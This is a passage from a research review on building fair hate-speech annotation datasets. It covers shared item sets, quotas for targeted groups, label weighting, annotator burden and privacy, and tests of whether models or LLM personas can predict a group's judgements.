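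A team can avoid the problem by combining disputed items with a random sample of ordinary ones in the shared set and reporting results for the two separately. If the team knows each item's chance of selection, it can also calculate an average for the whole corpus by giving more weight to the kinds of items it undersampled. Kennedy and colleagues sampled their ordinary comments in a way that allows this. This weighting does not work for hand-picked reference comments, nominated items or synthetic posts, because nobody knows how many similar items each one represents.

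### Datasets in which everyone labels everything

Some research datasets go further and have every annotator label every item. In one part of the dataset described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans judged the safety of the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. Fleisig and colleagues later used these ratings to test filters for careless annotators. Among the five datasets in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, the one with the most labels per item after DICES has fewer than nine.

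Aroyo and colleagues wanted every annotator to rate every conversation so they could compare groups with more confidence. They recruited roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white annotators across three age groups. After they removed 19 people for poor-quality work, 104 remained, including 23 Black and 25 white annotators.

The conversations came from a collection of about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe replies. The team balanced its selection between conversations that earlier annotators or experts had called safe and ones they had called unsafe. Experts later classed a little over 40% as benign and divided the rest about evenly between debatable, moderate and extreme harm. The experts therefore considered about a fifth of this shared set debatable, but social groups did not necessarily disagree about those conversations.

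The 123 annotators produced 43,050 sets of ratings, more than enough for five sets on every conversation in the original collection. Even so, comparisons between groups on any one conversation are imprecise. With 23 Black and 25 white annotators, a 20-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points. The dataset is also of little use for studying Muslims or LGBTQ people, because its demographic data cover only gender, race or ethnicity, and age.

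The scarcity of such datasets limits what researchers can study. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which uses the polarisation index discussed earlier, does not identify the individual comments that one group labels differently from everyone else, and cites this scarcity as the reason.

### How many annotators a reliable comparison needs

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied how many labels it takes to tell a better AI model from a worse one. They simulated one model whose answers followed those of human annotators, and made a worse version by randomly changing some of its answers. They drew repeated samples from real datasets, varying the number of items and labels per item, and checked whether a statistical test could identify the better model.

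Pandita and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when the same people label many items. Most earlier calculations treated every label as if it came from a new person. But if ten annotators each label 100 items, the 1,000 labels still reflect the habits of only ten people. The researchers therefore kept the same sampled annotators across all items in one set of simulations and drew new ones for each item in another.

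On the chatbot conversations from DICES, keeping the same annotators weakened the evidence. One measure compared the full spread of the models' answers with that of the humans' answers. With this measure, when 30% of the worse model's answers had been changed, 1,000 labels were enough in both simulations, but the best allocation shifted from 40 annotators on each of 25 items to 100 annotators on each of ten.

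Another measure compared only the most common answers. With 20% of the answers changed, telling the models apart required 25,000 labels if every item had new annotators, and even 50,000 were not enough if the same annotators labelled every item. Reporting only majority votes for a shared set therefore wastes much of the labelling that was paid for.

In the toxicity data from Kumar and colleagues, where the same five people rated each batch of 20 comments, accounting for the batches also increased the number of labels needed, from 500 to 2,500 on the measure that used the most common answers. Because each comment had so few annotators, Pandita and colleagues had to draw the same people repeatedly to simulate larger groups, so these figures are less reliable than those from DICES.

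These results concern differences between models, and Pandita and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work. Correlation between one person's labels also affects estimates for groups. In the earlier example, 45 LGBTQ annotators supply 270 labels on six shared items. If the correlation between one person's labels is 0.2, those labels are about as informative as 135 independent ones for estimating the group's average. If comparisons between groups also required 100 annotators on each side, a project with random recruitment would need about 2,200 people to include 100 who are LGBTQ.

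### Deliberate overlap in preference data

Developers also train chatbots on preference data, in which people choose the best of several answers to a prompt. The annotators of these datasets usually have very few items in common. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that even when a dataset's annotators are diverse, they often rate different responses, so the problem of Amina and Ben arises again.

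The Community Alignment dataset deliberately includes prompts that many annotators share. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators wrote some of the prompts and the team supplied others, and 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each. Two well-known earlier datasets, PRISM and HH, have one annotator per prompt.

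Zhang and colleagues call theirs the first preference dataset with overlap of this kind. That claim needs some qualification, since *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* reports that three to five people rated each response in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset. However, HelpSteer2 at first included only the average scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), and the individual ratings were released later. Outside researchers need to see who gave which answer before they can use overlap to compare annotators.

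Ten annotators per prompt are enough to show that people disagree, but not to show how a small group differs from the rest. If the group makes up 4.5% of the annotators, a prompt with ten labels has only a 37% chance of including anyone from it.

If all the answers in a shared set express similar values, annotators with different values have no way to show it. When producing answers for people to choose between, Zhang and colleagues looked at sets of four that a language model had generated independently. On average across 21 models, only 15% of these sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. When the team asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

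Zhang and colleagues trained models to favour particular values, using an AI judge to pick the preferred answers. Models trained on independently generated answers did little better than chance against the originals, while those trained on deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge also scored the results, so the experiment does not tell us whether people would have preferred the trained models. Still, it shows that training on many comparisons is of little use if none of them involves a real difference in values. A shared set made up only of clear cases has a similar weakness.

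### Who has proposed what

Different researchers have proposed the parts of this design. Kennedy and colleagues placed shared items in otherwise randomly assigned batches, but chose clear examples. Aroyo and colleagues had everyone label a set that included debatable conversations, but that set was the entire dataset. *Activating the Annotator* supplies criteria for disputed items, and up to 56 people labelled each of its posts, but these posts were not part of a larger corpus either. Zhang and colleagues combined overlap with answers designed to bring out disagreement, but for general preferences rather than harm to particular groups.

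None of these works proposes the full combination, in which a large project assigns most items at random and gives everyone a small set that includes disputed items about each group of interest. None has tested whether adding such a set leads to a better filter. The case for the combination rests on the arithmetic and on how well the separate parts have worked.

### The items outside the shared set

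In the earlier example of a ten-thousand-item dataset, the 30 Muslims among the 1,500 annotators supplied only about 12 labels on the 200 items about Muslims. If the team gives six of those items to all 1,500 annotators, it gets 180 labels from Muslims on those six. This takes 9,000 labels in total and costs about $1,500.

The other 194 items are unchanged, and about 183 of them still have no label from a Muslim annotator. The shared set measures how Muslims and others differ on its six items and can help correct for strict or lenient annotators across the whole dataset, but it cannot identify which of the 194 contain harm that non-Muslims missed. If the six include both missed and amplified harm, the team also doesn't know in which direction to correct a given label.

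The team can use the six items to decide whether the others need more work. If Muslims and non-Muslims give similar answers on all six, including jokes like the one about the airport queue, there is less reason to spend money on relabelling the rest. If they differ by 20 or 30 points, the team has to get Muslim annotators to label the other 194 items or find a way to predict their answers.

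## Assigning items by group and predicting missing judgements

The project has to control who receives the items about Muslims outside a shared set if it wants Muslim annotators to label them. It can set a *quota*, which reserves some of the annotator places on each item for members of the group the item targets. A quota guarantees that members of the group label each item, but they then read more abuse about themselves, and the project has to know who belongs to which group. Several research teams have therefore tried to predict a group's answers instead of collecting them.

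### How a quota works

The project identifies the group that an item targets, reserves some of the item's annotator places for members of that group, and fills the rest at random. Suppose LGBTQ people make up 4.5% of the annotator pool, and the project reserves three of the six places on each of 1,000 comments about them. At 17 cents a label, the 6,000 labels cost $1,020. Random assignment would need about 66 labels per comment to get an average of three from LGBTQ annotators, which would cost roughly $11,000 in total.

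*Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) used a quota to study YouTube comments on American news videos. In a pilot without quotas, 66% of the annotators were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. The team wanted 20 annotators for each batch of 30 comments. For the main study, it reserved six places for each political identity and gave the last two to whoever accepted first. With random assignment at the pilot's shares, only about 2% of batches would have had six or more Independents. The final pool was 35% Democrat, 35% Republican and 30% Independent.

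That quota was easy to run because every batch needed the same mix of people. A quota for targeted groups needs a different mix for each item, and it can only cover groups the project can recruit. *ModelCitizens*, which reserved half its labels for the targeted group, covers eight of the 13 groups in its source material, partly because those eight were well represented on Prolific.

Even if three members of a group are guaranteed to rate each item, the result may depend on which three are chosen when the group's members disagree with each other, as with the reclaimed slurs in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*.

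Quotas also bring back the confounding between annotator group and item type that random assignment avoids, so Muslim annotators also need to label either some ordinary items or a shared set that everyone labels.

### Finding out whom an item targets

Someone has to decide whom an item is about before the reserved places can be filled. Sachdeva and colleagues report Krippendorff's alphas of 0.60 to 0.75 for annotators' judgements of whom a comment in the Berkeley corpus targeted. That is better agreement than on the hate speech questions, but it still leaves the targets of many comments in doubt. The researchers add that annotators' own identities may affect which targets they notice.

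Software also sometimes misidentifies the groups that a comment targets. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a language model to name these groups. On 100 comments they had labelled by hand, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least one right group 81% of the time. A third of the groups it missed were racial and nearly a quarter were religious.

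When the project fails to recognise which group an item targets, it assigns annotators at random. A comment about LGBTQ people with six randomly assigned annotators has a 24% chance of being seen by at least one LGBTQ annotator. If the project recognises 80% of such comments, about 15% of all comments about LGBTQ people will still have no LGBTQ annotator. The overlooked comments are likely to be those that never name the group, for which its members' knowledge matters most.

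A project can reduce these misses by asking a first round of annotators which group an item targets and accepting any group that at least one of them marks. Suppose each outsider has a 40% chance of recognising that a coded joke is about Muslims. A majority of three will recognise it 35% of the time, while at least one of the three will do so 78% of the time. This rule also produces more false alarms, which use up reserved places on items that do not need them.

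Naming the wrong group does more damage than a false alarm. If the airport joke about Muslims is labelled in the first round as a joke about Arabs, the reserved places go to Arab annotators, some of whom are Christian. The dataset then records their answers as the targeted group's view.

Projects can misclassify annotators too. *Activating the Annotator* used Prolific's screening questions to recruit people with and without relevant personal experience, then asked them directly about their connection to the topic. The two sets of answers matched for 97 of the 104 people. The other seven had all been recruited as outsiders but said they had direct experience. Five of them were among the 12 people recruited as outsiders for religion. The screening question had asked about something narrower than the experience the researchers wanted to exclude.

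### Items with several targets

Sachdeva and colleagues closely examined a comment that insulted a Black woman. For such a comment, a project could reserve places for Black people, for women or for Black women. A Black man and a white woman each belong to one of the targeted groups but may miss an insult that depends on the combination. Reserving three places for Black women is the closest match, but Black women may be only half as common in the pool as Black people in general. Reserving three places for each broad group and three for outsiders takes nine labels instead of six.

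When a comment targets several groups, Fleisig and colleagues count a member of any of them as a member of the target. This is practical, but it works poorly when a comment sets two groups against each other. If someone writes that Muslim immigrants are a danger to gay people, both groups are in some sense the subject, and they may disagree about whether the comment is harmful and to whom. Averaging their answers would hide that disagreement, so a labelling project has to keep separate labels for each group and decide which harm it is asking about.

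### How much the group's labels should count

Suppose a comment about LGBTQ people has three in-group and three out-group labels. A plain average gives LGBTQ annotators half the say, although they make up 4.5% of the pool. Survey researchers usually correct for this kind of oversampling with weights. Each person's weight is their group's share of the pool divided by its share of the panel:

in-group weight = 0.045 / 0.5 = 0.09

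out-group weight = 0.955 / 0.5 = 1.91

The six weights add up to six, so if all three LGBTQ annotators call the comment harmful and all three outsiders call it harmless, the weighted share of "harmful" votes is 3 × 0.09 / 6, or 4.5%, compared with 50% without weights. Weighting restores the pool's average opinion, but this cancels most of the influence the group gained from the reserved places.

These weights also waste labels. If opinions vary equally within the two groups, six labels weighted this way estimate the pool's average about as precisely as 3.3 randomly assigned ones. A team that only wants the pool's average is better off without a quota. A quota is still useful to a team that weights its final label this way if the team also keeps the group's answers separately, because it can then see where they differ from the other annotators' answers.

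The team can choose other weights. Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to the targeted group, and let m_in and m_out be the shares of in-group and out-group annotators who call the item harmful. The combined score is:

score = w × m_in + (1 − w) × m_out

The table applies three values of w to three kinds of comment from the earlier examples.

| Weight given to the group (w) | 90% of the group and 40% of outsiders see harm | 90% of the group and 10% of outsiders see harm | 10% of the group and 60% of outsiders see harm |
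|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (its share of the pool) | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 (equal weight per group) | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 (the group alone) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the label in every column flips between the top and bottom rows. In the last column, the larger w clears a comment that outsiders would have flagged, so raising w does not always make a filter stricter.

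The team cannot determine from the labels which row to use. Even with perfect estimates of m_in and m_out for every item, it would not know what w should be, because that depends on the moral question of whose judgement ought to count.

Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, because the harm falls mainly on them and they probably have the most relevant experience. These reasons support different policies. If experience is what matters, the group deserves extra weight on items that take some knowledge to understand, and so does an outsider with the same knowledge. But being most affected gives members a claim to extra weight even when everyone understands the insult equally well. Fleisig and colleagues want the group's view to serve as a warning that a label may be wrong or that a human moderator should look at the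 comment, but they do not conclude that the group should always overrule the majority.

One argument for giving each person equal weight is that a platform's rules bind everyone who uses it, and people whose comments a filter removes also have a stake in the decision. Another is that giving some groups extra weight requires someone to decide which groups qualify. If every targeted group qualifies, white annotators get extra weight on comments about white people, including criticism of racism, and believers get it on criticism of their religion. If only disadvantaged groups qualify, the team has to draw up and defend a list.

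However, giving each person equal weight is not neutral either. On a comment about LGBTQ people, it gives 95.5% of the weight to people the comment does not attack. The pool is also made up of whoever happened to join it, and in the pilot by Weerasooriya and colleagues, two-thirds were Democrats. A team that wants to count citizens equally would have to weight its pool to match the country's population.

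Some of this conflict arises because projects use one label to answer two questions. The first is whether a comment demeans LGBTQ people, and their answers to it deserve much more than 4.5% of the weight. The second is whether a platform should remove demeaning comments, and everyone the rule affects should have a say in that. A project can train its filter mainly on the group's answers to the first question and leave the second to whoever sets the platform's rules. This still leaves hard cases, such as a religious group that finds any criticism of its doctrine demeaning.

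### The burden on annotators from attacked groups

In the earlier ten-thousand-item example, 30 Muslim annotators label 20 items each, and 200 of the items are about Muslims. Under random assignment, a Muslim annotator reads an average of 0.4 items about Muslims. If the project reserves three places for Muslim annotators on each of the 200 items, it needs 600 labels from them, which is all the labels those 30 people have time to give. Each of them will then read only items about Muslims, 20 in total and a fiftyfold increase, while a non-Muslim annotator will still read fewer than one such item on average.

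Full-time moderators have sued Facebook and other companies over trauma from the material they reviewed. Their work often involves graphic images and video, so it is a poor guide to the effect of reading 20 comments. But it does show that exposure is a burden a project has to justify, and a quota concentrates that burden on the people the comments attack.

Besides the 30% limit on likely toxic comments, Goyal and colleagues took several precautions when they recruited African American and LGBTQ annotators. They told annotators that their identity determined which pool they joined and that the labels were for research. The contractor assured the researchers that it paid at least the local minimum wage, and annotators could use a chatroom for support.

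That limit depends on Perspective API, which misses a lot of coded hostility, so annotators may have read more abuse than a 30% limit would allow. The study's design probably protected them better than the limit did. Every pool labelled every comment, so only a third of the comments an LGBTQ annotator might receive came from the set about LGBTQ people. If the 30% limit applied equally to each set, about one comment in ten was both about the annotator's own group and likely to be toxic. A project can achieve the same dilution by mixing ordinary items into each person's batch or by recruiting more members of the group, but both cost money.

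Sachdeva and colleagues would rather make majority-group annotators more sensitive than rely on minority annotators in this way. They suggest that the project examine an annotator's labels when that person's ratings lean significantly for or against a group, and intervene if necessary.

Finding the right people would be difficult. Annotators in the Berkeley data rated only a handful of comments about each group, so most of the individual estimates were too uncertain to act on. An intervention that only makes people more sensitive could also backfire, since outsiders in *ModelCitizens* saw more harm than Black annotators did in posts about Black people shown on their own.

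Some evidence suggests that a short exercise can change outsiders' ratings. In *Activating the Annotator*, a chatbot conversation about people's own lives raised the harm ratings of annotators without relevant experience by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. But the study had found no overall gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings, so we cannot tell whether the outsiders had begun to notice what members of the group notice or had just become warier. Testing this would require labels from both groups on posts they are known to read differently.

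### The privacy cost of recording identity

A quota requires information about annotators that some of them would rather not give, such as their religion or sexual orientation. Fleisig and colleagues point out that it may be dangerous for people to identify themselves as members of a group that faces serious persecution.

Removing names from a dataset gives annotators limited privacy. Fleisig and colleagues used toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues, which included a demographic profile and survey answers for each annotator. More than 91% of the distinct profiles belonged to only one annotator each. Anyone who knew enough about an annotator from another source could find that person's row and read the rest of their data.

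Goyal and colleagues sensibly left recruitment to the contractor and received only pseudonymised labels, so they never handled the annotators' personal details. But anyone who linked a pseudonym in the LGBTQ pool to a real person would still learn that person's sexual orientation or gender identity.

Less intrusive questions can replace some demographic ones when a team wants to predict ratings. Fleisig and colleagues found that annotators' race, the kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem together predicted their ratings as well as a full demographic profile did. This does not help a team fill reserved places, because a person's choice of social media does not establish that they are Muslim or gay.

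### Asking people to guess another group's view

*Vicarious annotation* asks annotators how they think other people would label an item, which avoids recruiting the group itself. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) describes it as a way to break down disagreement between people with opposing values. If outsiders could guess accurately, a project could learn a group's view without asking its members to read abuse or disclose who they are.

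Weerasooriya and colleagues tested this with their political annotators. Each person said whether a comment offended them and whether they thought it would offend people of the other two political identities. Because the quota assigned at least six people of each identity to every comment, the team could compare these guesses with those people's own answers.

Republicans were the worst at predicting what would offend others, and the paper concludes that none of the groups could do it reliably. In one example, a commenter wrote that Donald Trump and everyone associated with the attack on the Capitol should be in prison. Republicans expected Independents to be as offended as they were, but Independents were not offended. The judgements they were trying to predict were also inconsistent, since even Democrats and Independents, the two groups that agreed most, reached only moderate agreement about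 what offended them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Political opponents may misjudge each other for reasons that do not apply to religion or race. *ModelCitizens* is more relevant here, because its outsiders were in effect guessing whether a post would be toxic *to the targeted group*. They overestimated the harm to Black people in isolated posts and underestimated the harm to Asians, so no single correction would fix their guesses. Someone who has never come across a particular dog whistle also cannot guess how it sounds to people who have.

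### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

Fleisig and colleagues built a model that predicts what members of the targeted group would say about a comment. It has two parts:

- One part predicts how offensive a particular annotator will find a comment, from 0 to 4. It receives the comment along with a written description of the annotator, covering demographics and experiences online. The team trained it on the ratings from Kumar and colleagues.
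- The other part is the model that names the groups a comment targets.

To estimate a group's view, the system identifies the targeted group, finds the annotators who belong to it, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. These estimates differed from the actual average rating of the targeted group's members by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that used only the text. The system was also better than the text-only model at predicting how much members would disagree, which could help a project find items that divide the group.

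The model's typical error of 0.59 points is large enough to hide a half-point gap between two groups' average ratings, which would be a substantial difference. Some of that error must come from the test labels. Each comment had five raters, and about 16% of raters were LGBTQ, so a comment with any LGBTQ rater had 1.4 of them on average. The group's "average" was therefore often one person's opinion, which no model could predict exactly.

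The errors were also uneven. The system's predictions for transgender annotators were among its least accurate, missing their ratings by more than 1.24 points. Such models may also omit groups with few annotators. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements*, which uses the Berkeley corpus, keeps the Asian, Black, Latinx and white groups. It omits the Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander groups, which are among those that random assignment serves worst.

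Fleisig and colleagues write that such a model is "no substitute for adequate representation". They suggest using it to find comments where a community's opinion would be especially valuable. A project could then send its few in-group annotators the comments with the largest predicted gap, although it would still overlook harms absent from the model's training data.

### Language models that answer as a group member

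A language model can produce labels without being trained on annotators' ratings. For example, a team can tell it to answer as a 40-year-old Muslim woman. Researchers call such a description a *persona*.

Giorgi and colleagues tested personas on the Berkeley corpus. They tried four small open models and reported most of their results for Solar, whose answers changed the most when it was given a persona. For each of the 136,000 human annotations, they gave Solar the annotator's traits and asked it to label the same comment. They then compared groups of personas as they had compared groups of people, by type of annotator and type of target.

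Personas with a given trait differed significantly from the rest in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations, compared with 900 for people. In the 36 combinations where both differed significantly, the two differences showed no sign of matching. Their intensities, which measure how one-sided the disagreements were and in which direction, had a correlation of −0.105. With only 36 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.42 to 0.23, but even the top of that range is too low for a close match. The other three models gave similar results.

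One exception was that both real and simulated men saw more hate in comments about gay people than others did. A project could not have known in advance that simulated ratings would match real ones for this combination of rater and target group but not for most others.

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, report more favourable results with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They had it label 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups, using a persona from the targeted group and one from outside it. The table shows F1 scores for short personas and for the model with no persona.

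| Targeted group | In-group persona | Out-group persona | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.795 |
| Mexican | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.639 |
| Muslim | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.715 |
| Jewish | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| LGBTQ | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.669 |
| Women | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.756 |

The model did better with the in-group persona than with the out-group persona every time, as the paper emphasises. But it did best for all six groups with no persona, which contradicts the paper's statement that the no-persona version usually fell between the other two.

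The test also cannot show whether a Muslim persona answers as Muslims would, because Gajewska and colleagues scored the answers against labels from ordinary crowd workers. If the persona had correctly identified a harm that those workers missed, its answer would have counted as a mistake.

The team also had the model write longer personas with the help of Wikipedia. One was Mrs Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic from a small town who worries about moral decline and wants stricter border controls. She is an example of how a persona can turn a group into a stereotype. With these longer personas, Gemini matched the crowd's labels better overall, but the white persona now did better than the Black one on statements about Black people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports moderate agreement between persona and human labels, and finds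 that the best way to mix the two varied between datasets.

### What newer models change

The models in these experiments are old and mostly small, so their failures may be weak evidence about what current models can do. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer the Berkeley corpus's ten questions without personas. It placed the models on the scale established by the human annotators' ratings to compare how readily each model reported hatefulness.

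A separate scale that Sachdeva and Boudol built from the models' ratings alone ranked the comments in much the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human annotator, and their thresholds depended on whom a comment was about. Of 126 combinations of model and targeted group, 82 showed a significant shift in threshold. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general strictness would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

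The result for Muslims does not establish that the models detect harms that outsiders miss, because the corpus's scale comes from a mostly white pool with 56 Muslims in it. The models' labels may be closer to Muslims' own judgements than the average annotator's labels are, or they may be further away because they overstate the harm. Sachdeva and Boudol say that their results are not an argument for replacing human annotators on such tasks.

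In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three datasets with many labels per item to compare models' predictions with and without an annotator's demographic profile. In a third version, they also asked the model to reason about how someone with that profile might react to the text.

The profile made almost no difference to predictions for individual annotators. Across the models that the team prompted without further training, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive labels) was 58.7% without the profile and 58.8% with the profile and reasoning. The rank correlation between predicted and actual average answers rose from 0.27 to 0.30 for demographic groups, and from 0.43 to 0.54 for all of an item's annotators together.

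Averaging explains much of this pattern. If individual quirks add a variance of σ² to one person's answer, they add only σ²/n to the average of n people's answers. In one person's answer, this variance hides the small part that demographics could help to predict. No single trait, such as race or age, accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in people's answers to the same item. In the average of 25 people's answers, the variance from quirks is a twenty-fifth as large, so an improvement in predicting the part linked to demographics becomes visible.

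These results make the earlier failures look less conclusive, because a profile that doesn't help predict one Muslim's answer can still help predict the average of many. However, much of the gain came unexpectedly from better estimates of how the *general* population would see the text, because a model given a profile was less likely to predict that everybody agreed.

Missed harm depends on how a group's reaction to a particular item differs from its usual strictness, which was part of c in the equation for annotators' labels. Wang and colleagues tested whether the models could predict the direction of these differences. Only the prompted models that reasoned about the profile did significantly better than chance, and they were right less than 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study did not separately analyse items that targeted the annotator's own group, where the reactions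 may be stronger and easier to predict.

### Why every substitute needs real labels

Outsiders' guesses and the outputs of trained models and personas all look like a group's labels. Whether they match the group's judgement can only be checked by comparing them with labels from its members.

Overall accuracy is a misleading test of predicted labels. In *ModelCitizens*, the targeted group and outsiders agreed on 72.5% of posts, so a program that copied the outsiders' labels would match the targeted group 72.5% of the time without any information about the group. A useful substitute for the group's labels has to do better than that, and in particular has to be right about the posts on which the two sides differ. To identify those posts, the team needs labels from both sides on the same items.

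Random assignment yields too few labels from group members on items about their own group to test a substitute for their judgements. In the ten-thousand-item example, it produced about 12 labels from Muslims on items about Muslims. If a substitute matched 80% of such labels, the standard error would be about 12 percentage points, too large to distinguish the substitute from the program that copies outsiders. With one label from a Muslim on each of 400 such items, the standard error would fall to 2 points.

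Substitutes for a group's own annotators save little labelling in small projects. If only 200 items are about Muslims, the team may as well have Muslims label them all. If 20,000 items are about Muslims, reserving three places on each for Muslim annotators would take 60,000 labels, while reserving three on each item in a test sample of 400 would take 1,200. A substitute that passed the test could then label the rest, or pick out the items that most need a Muslim annotator.

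The test sample has to be random, because a team that tests only items on which the substitute predicts a disagreement will miss the dog whistles that the substitute labels harmless. The team also has to repeat the test when it changes the model or collects newer comments, because a model that detected last year's coded phrases may not detect their replacements.
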